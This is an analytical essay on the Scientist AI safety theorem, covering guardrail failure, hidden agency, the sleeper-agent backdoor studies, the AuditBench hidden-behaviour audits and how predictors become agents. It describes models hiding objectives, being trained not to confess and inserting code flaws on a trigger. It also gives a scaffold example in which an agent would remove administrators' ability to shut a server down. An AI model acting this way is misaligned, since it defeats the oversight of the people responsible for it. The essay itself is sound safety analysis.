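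But there is no reason for the required share to stay at 5%. A guardrail fails when its answers to the relevant questions are wrong by enough, however many other questions exist. In the first example, danger required squared errors on those questions to be five times their usual size. If that multiple and the usual error per question stay the same with a million dimensions, the required share is only 0.05% and the exponent is about 202. The extra dimensions then add no protection, and the rarity of dangerous networks depends on the same small number as the enrichment that could cancel it.

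### Answers that move together

In the sphere, each answer can vary independently. A real network computes all its answers with shared weights, so one internal change can shift thousands of them. The table keeps the average share at 1% and the dangerous share at 5%, but reduces the number of independent ways the answers can vary.

| Independent dimensions | Relevant to harm | Upper limit on the dangerous fraction |
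|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 × 10^-90 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in a billion |
| 100 | 1 | 13% |

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the fraction in this example is so small almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. If they came in ten groups, each with a single cause, the fraction would be 10^-20. If one fault caused them all, it would be 1%.

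Suppose a fault made the Predictor give the same estimate of harm whether or not the scaffold released a reply. The estimated added risk would always be zero, so the guardrail would approve every reply. The chatbot's harmful replies would get through without any plan by the network.

An untrained network that answers about 50% to everything has this fault. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting near 50% may help safety, because the estimated probability of harm may have to be very low for a danger to be missed. That is true of a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm, but their guardrail compares two estimates, and both may be 50%.

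Training should correct a fault this broad. The design requires safety-relevant queries to carry a minimum share of the training weight, so a network that failed on all of them would have a noticeably higher loss. A fault limited to one unusual kind of conversation could survive training much more easily. If safety queries carried 5% of the weight and that kind of conversation made up one in 1,000 of them, it would account for only 1/20,000 of the training weight.

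### Errors that training barely penalizes

Bengio and colleagues concede that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, which are changes to the network that barely affect its training score. Networks in the same band can differ a lot along these directions, so a typical network's errors tend to lie along them.

In the example with 10,000 dimensions, suppose that errors on the 100 harm-relevant questions are penalized a tenth as much as other errors of the same size. The typical share of error on those questions would rise from 1% to about 9%. Most networks in the band would then exceed the 5% threshold, so dangerous networks would be common. Giving safety queries more weight would help, but designers would need to know which queries matter.

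The limit on enrichment is also an assumption. Bengio and colleagues argue that, without a reward for consequences, training could favour dangerous networks only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something the training algorithm responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss. This is a good reason to expect less enrichment than in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the enrichment is small.

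Training can favour one kind of network over another for reasons unrelated to consequences. By the description-length argument, a search procedure with a bad criterion may be simpler than an honest one. If both predict equally well, they belong to the same loss band, and training may reach the simpler one more often. This preference for simplicity could also raise R_shell, since random weights may likewise produce simple procedures more often than complicated ones.

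Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer would either show up in the system's explanations or need a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalizes. But the penalty is weak on questions that rarely appear in training. If an optimizer distorted answers only on those questions, its errors would lie along a flat direction, meaning they would barely change the training loss.

### Searching for counterexamples

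The paper proposes a way to look for evidence against the theorem's assumptions. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starts, sort them by loss and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

Finding no dangerous networks in a random sample would not prove the claim, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If a sample of 1,000 contained none, the true fraction could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. To support a limit of one in a billion, testers would have to sample about three billion networks. They would also need the exact posterior to apply the definition of danger, and they could calculate it only for small artificial problems.

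Researchers could test enrichment more directly by checking whether quantities such as the slope and curvature of the loss predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If so, training may be favouring dangerous networks through these quantities. For bands that random weights almost never reach, Bengio and colleagues suggest methods from statistical physics that estimate how common different loss levels are.

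According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing models, which loses the mathematical guarantees. Either experiment could show whether the method makes models more honest, but neither could measure a probability as small as the theorem requires.

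### What the architecture contributes

The safety argument depends mostly on the training process and the rarity of dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues treat statelessness only as a further mitigation, but it also simplifies the geometry, because a stateless Predictor is a fixed list of answers, one per query. A network with memory could answer the same query differently after each possible history.

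Limiting the output to a probability determines what kind of answer goes on that list. The bound has no term for serial depth, so capping serial depth would reduce the bound only if it lowered R_shell or C_bad. The Explainer makes the calculation more efficient, but the proof doesn't use it as an independent check.

The paper also leaves out several sources of harm:

- People may misuse an honest Predictor.
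- A scaffold may use the Predictor to act as an agent.
- Several Predictors may interact.
- The Predictor may make honest, uncoordinated mistakes because it lacks data or computation.
- Someone may attack the system through its queries, or choose its prior or training data to steer the answers.

The argument that coordinated deception is improbable also applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones. If a guardrail decides whether a single dangerous experiment goes ahead, one moderate error might be enough to make it fail, and such errors need not be rare.

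LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, therefore make the Predictor one of several safeguards. In their example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Their design also includes independent verification, limits on the agent's tools and permissions, and separate monitoring, so a false estimate from the Predictor would not by itself let a harmful action through.

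## Whether the constraints remove hidden agency or limit its expression

The extra safeguards in that design would matter most if the Predictor had a goal of its own and the architectural constraints only restrained it. The claim that the constraints remove hidden agency is easy to confuse with the claim that they limit its expression. If they remove it, the network's weights contain no goal that would show if someone lifted the constraints. If they only limit it, the weights may contain such a goal, but it has fewer ways to affect anything.

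Constraints that apply only while a network is in use can't remove hidden agency, because they don't change the weights. The weights stay the same when the scaffold rounds the output, clears the memory or compares the answer with those of four other networks. If the weights contain no hidden goal, that is because of how developers trained them.

The formal guarantee in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is about limiting the expression of hidden agency. Under the guarantee, a Predictor is dangerous only if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the risk of harm too much, so a network with a goal would count as safe if the guardrail always blocked that goal. However, Bengio and colleagues say they aim to remove hidden agency. Earlier researchers looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, while Bengio and colleagues want to "train the AI within the box" so that it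 is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

### Running the same weights without the constraints

The natural way to test whether the constraints remove hidden agency is to lift them and see what the network does. The scaffold can lift three of them without changing the network's weights. It can restore memory by adding a log of earlier questions and answers to each query, allow longer reasoning by passing the network's conclusions back to it for many rounds, and allow open-ended output by building text from the network's probabilities one token at a time. Comparing all eight combinations of these constraints, with each either on or off, would show which constraint had been preventing a behaviour.

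Testers would also need a way to recognize a goal. Bengio and colleagues note that intention is hard to establish but has a statistical signature, because a system with a goal reliably reaches an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never reach.

Lifting the constraints can introduce a goal that the weights didn't contain. If the network continues a memo by an ambitious general, an accurate continuation will express the general's ambitions. Testers should therefore use texts by different writers. If the network's continuations of the memo, a recipe and a child's letter all favoured the same outcome, the bias would probably come from the network. Fine-tuning the network to write freely would make the results harder to interpret, because it changes the weights being tested.

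A positive result would show that the constraints didn't remove the hidden agency, but a negative result is weaker evidence and can't prove that they did. The network might detect the test, or its goal might affect its behavior only in situations that the testers didn't create.

### The dispute over what training produces

In a September 2026 post, Bengio traces the goals of current AI models to two parts of their training. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, and after training they still act as if they will be rewarded. Scientist AI's training leaves out both influences, since it treats human text as claims to explain and scores only the distance from a posterior. If that works, the weights contain no goal, and the limits on output, memory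 and computation are a safeguard in case it doesn't.

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running debate about AI safety, thought the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. One commenter imagined a classifier that rates chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player once someone treats its outputs as moves, although nothing in the network has changed. The commenter also expected a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world to form some about itself, so that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might come to represent itself as one.

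The same commenter argued that the contrast with reinforcement learning does not hold at high capability. The 2025 paper says that a reward-maximizing agent changes the world to increase its reward, while Scientist AI changes only its own parameters. But reinforcement learning also works by changing parameters, so the difference must be in what each kind of training selects for.

Another participant defended the approach on those terms, arguing that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it scores outcomes, if those outcomes are far in the future, and if the system gets rapid feedback from the world. A system that takes many actions per second for years and is scored on a company's share price is at one extreme, and a network scored directly on its answers is at the other. Reinforcement learning for language models falls between them but is much milder than the first. The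 participant conceded that an agent could still arise by accident in a network scored directly on its answers, but saw no reason to think this equally likely everywhere on the scale.

The critic agreed that the proposals probably all reduce agency, but expected them to fail against superhuman capability. A network that predicts the world well enough will contain information about how agents deceive people and how copies of an AI could collude to get around a safeguard. Having this information doesn't give the network a motive to use it, so the objection doesn't show that the constraints fail to remove hidden agency. The objection is stronger if the constraints only limit how that agency is expressed, because a hidden agent with better knowledge would find more ways around the same constraints.

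The critic also suggested that a network could choose among several world models that fit the data equally well. In principle, training towards a posterior penalizes that choice, because the posterior averages over all such models.

A further comment was about how much computation a method needs to reach a given ability. If risk grows in proportion to computation, a method that halves the risk per unit of computation but needs four times as much computation doubles the total risk. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined drawing random weights until a network happened to predict well. No training signal would push such a network towards a goal, yet the commenter doubted that anyone would consider it safer. The 2026 safety theorem depends on a more hopeful assumption about much the same case, that dangerous networks are rare among random networks with equal loss.

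### Behaviour that waits for a cue

Language models can have behaviour that ordinary use doesn't reveal. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour could teach them to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe of the models' internal activations could predict this kind of misbehaviour almost perfectly. However, a deliberately planted trigger may be easier to detect than a goal that arises by accident.

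In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not.

A single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had shown it in evaluations. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten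 guesses about its behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and many answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many samples of what the model predicted a user would write | 53.2% |
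| Chat, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last three methods worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the methods did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when it was new, so a stronger investigator might find more.

Success also depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour. With plain-text continuations, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours implanted through documents. For behaviours implanted through demonstrations, the gain over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared when training had explicitly penalized confessions.

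All three of the best methods for discovering a hidden goal need a model that writes text. For example, an auditor can't supply the opening words of an answer that consists of one number. The output constraint therefore removes some of the best ways to discover a hidden goal, as well as some ways the network could act on it. Auditors could recover these methods by building text from the network's probabilities, if developers gave them enough access.

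### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of not appearing in 900 tests. It would occur about ten times a day in a service that answers a million queries daily. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a way to estimate such risks from small samples.

For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. As they added queries, the logarithm of the highest probability followed a power law in the number of queries. For example, the worst of 100 queries might have a risk of 1 in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 a risk of 1 in 10^4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a risk of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

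The researchers used small samples, such as 900 queries, to forecast the risk of models giving dangerous information at larger scales, such as 90,000 queries. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how likely models were to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

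Designers would have to adapt the method for an inference network. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so each query has a probability of a harmful answer, but a stateless network always returns the same number for the same query. Designers could instead measure the size of the network's errors on questions with known posteriors and extrapolate to the largest error.

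The method also assumes the risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A network whose behavior depends on a particular cue may show no such trend. With the models from 2024, forecasters who tested only prompts dated 2023 would have predicted secure code at any scale.

### What carries over to a network trained on posteriors

The mechanism of dormant behaviour probably applies to inference networks too. Such a network has to respond to details of its context, so it could also learn a special response to a rare cue. Further training on queries without the cue would put little pressure on the network to unlearn that response.

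The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because the researchers implanted every behaviour deliberately. Most of the models learned from demonstrations, which Scientist AI's Predictor would treat as evidence about someone else's behaviour. The results apply more directly to guardrails that developers make by fine-tuning an existing language model, which may already have dormant behaviours.

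Behaviours implanted through documents are a more worrying precedent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on documents that described, but did not demonstrate, the behaviour of a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When told that they were PRISM-4, the models behaved as described. Scientist AI's training data will presumably include much writing about deceptive AI, some of it perhaps about Scientist AI itself.

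The rule of recording text as claims should prevent the Predictor from adopting what it reads. To test this, designers could train two small Predictors on the same data and give one thousands of extra documents that claim the Predictor understates chemical risks but contain no evidence about chemicals. If only that Predictor began to understate the risks, the rule would have failed.

### The value of limitation alone

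Constraints that only limit the expression of hidden agency can reduce risk as much as better training can. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a network with a hidden goal, and such a network causes serious harm 50% of the time when unconstrained. The overall risk is then 0.5%. Constraints that lower the chance of harm from 50% to 5% would reduce the overall risk to 0.05%, and so would training that made hidden goals ten times rarer. Doing both would reduce it to 0.005%.

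Limitation can also force a hidden agent to spread its plan over many small distortions, which gives spot checks more chances to catch one. But these benefits last only while the constraints stay in place. If users lifted them in a fifth of deployments, the chance of harm from a network with a hidden goal would rise from 5% to

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

The distinction between removal and limitation therefore matters most when people have a reason to relax the constraints.

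### Building an agent from a predictor

A few lines of scaffold code can turn a predictor into an agent:

1. List the actions the system could take.
2. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely the goal is if the system takes it, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

If the goal is to keep a server online for a year, the Predictor might estimate a 70% chance of success with regular restarts, 82% with a backup power supply and 97% with removing the administrators' ability to switch it off. The last estimate may be accurate. The loop would choose that action even though the weights contain no goal and nobody programmed it to act against administrators. A guardrail could block the action, but only if its definition of harm covered it. Removing all hidden agency would therefore not make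 every system built on the Predictor safe.

Asking for a whole plan creates a similar problem. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that the best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI. The plan may therefore be to let the AI act for itself. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of agents even without a reward function, because choosing high-probability plans may resemble maximizing a reward.

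The 2026 paper allows the system to use tools such as searches and simulations, but each use must reduce the error on the current question, and its result may enter the Predictor only as context. For any learned component that selects tools, only improved accuracy should count as success. The safety argument would not cover training the Predictor on the results of its own actions.

One commenter on LessWrong claimed that any system becomes an agent if people act on its advice. A defender of the approach replied that a powerful agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it would change them if people planned to respond differently. An oracle's answer, by contrast, depends only on what is true, except for forecasts that affect their own accuracy.

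This reply suggests asking the same question twice with opposite stakes, a test that works with all the constraints in place. The scaffold could ask for the probability that a hillside contains lithium, once with a note that a figure above 50% will start a mine and once with a note that it will stop one. An honest answer would be the same both times, while a network with the goal of getting the mine built would have reason to give a higher figure the first time.

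Bengio now wants to build agents from the honest predictor. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This would answer the practical objection that customers want agents. But an agent needs memory, long plans and a choice of actions, so its safety would depend much more on removing hidden agency than on limiting its expression.

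### Why users would lift the constraints

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to displace systems that only advise. The first is economic. People want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it, and a human who has to approve each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If the AI takes one minute over a decision and the reviewer takes nine, removing the reviewer would save nine minutes, while making the AI infinitely fast would save only one.

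Human review may also become less useful. Gwern describes how people who played chess with computer partners chose most of the moves themselves at first, but by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a question and what to look up. For example, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

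This comparison considers the best possible systems and leaves out how hard each is to train safely. Scientist AI also has some of the advantages, because its scaffold can run searches, propose experiments and use more computation on hard questions. But it does not learn from the consequences of its own choices, which can be a serious loss in fields with fast and reliable feedback.

The pressure doesn't affect all the constraints equally. Adding a memory or removing a human reviewer takes little effort and helps immediately, while rewarding the Predictor for outcomes requires further training. A developer can prevent both by keeping the weights on its own servers and controlling the scaffold. If anyone can download the weights, users can drop every constraint that isn't in the weights, and only the effects of training remain.

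### Constraints that apply during training

A constraint can help remove hidden agency if it applies during training. When training scores each query separately, it never directly rewards a plan that spans several queries, although experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among many learners can bring such a reward back. A network that has only ever produced probabilities has likewise never been rewarded for persuasive wording.

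The same applies to serial depth. A network trained with at most 8,600 serial steps can't learn to depend on a search that needs 20,000 steps in a single pass. But if developers trained a looped network with 32 loops and then ran it with eight, its weights could still contain habits formed using the deeper computation. A language model that developers later restricted to numbers would also keep whatever it had learned while writing freely.

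Removing the reward for a goal differs from penalizing signs of the goal, which can leave the goal in place. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess to their hidden behaviours. The models confessed far less often, but every one still showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Most of Scientist AI's constraints avoid this problem because they don't punish a network for revealing a goal. Its penalty for inconsistent answers is less clearly safe, since a network that already had a hidden goal could reduce the penalty by making its false answers more consistent.

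Removing the reward doesn't eliminate a goal that arises for another reason and never affects the training score. To measure how much the constraints help, researchers could train two groups of small networks on a task that could encourage hidden goals to form. They would apply a constraint to one group throughout training and to the other only in use, then lift it from both. If goal-directed behaviour appeared in 30 of 100 networks constrained only in use but 3 of 100 constrained throughout training, the constraint would have helped prevent the goals from forming. If it appeared equally often in both groups, the constraint would only have limited how the goals could affect behaviour.
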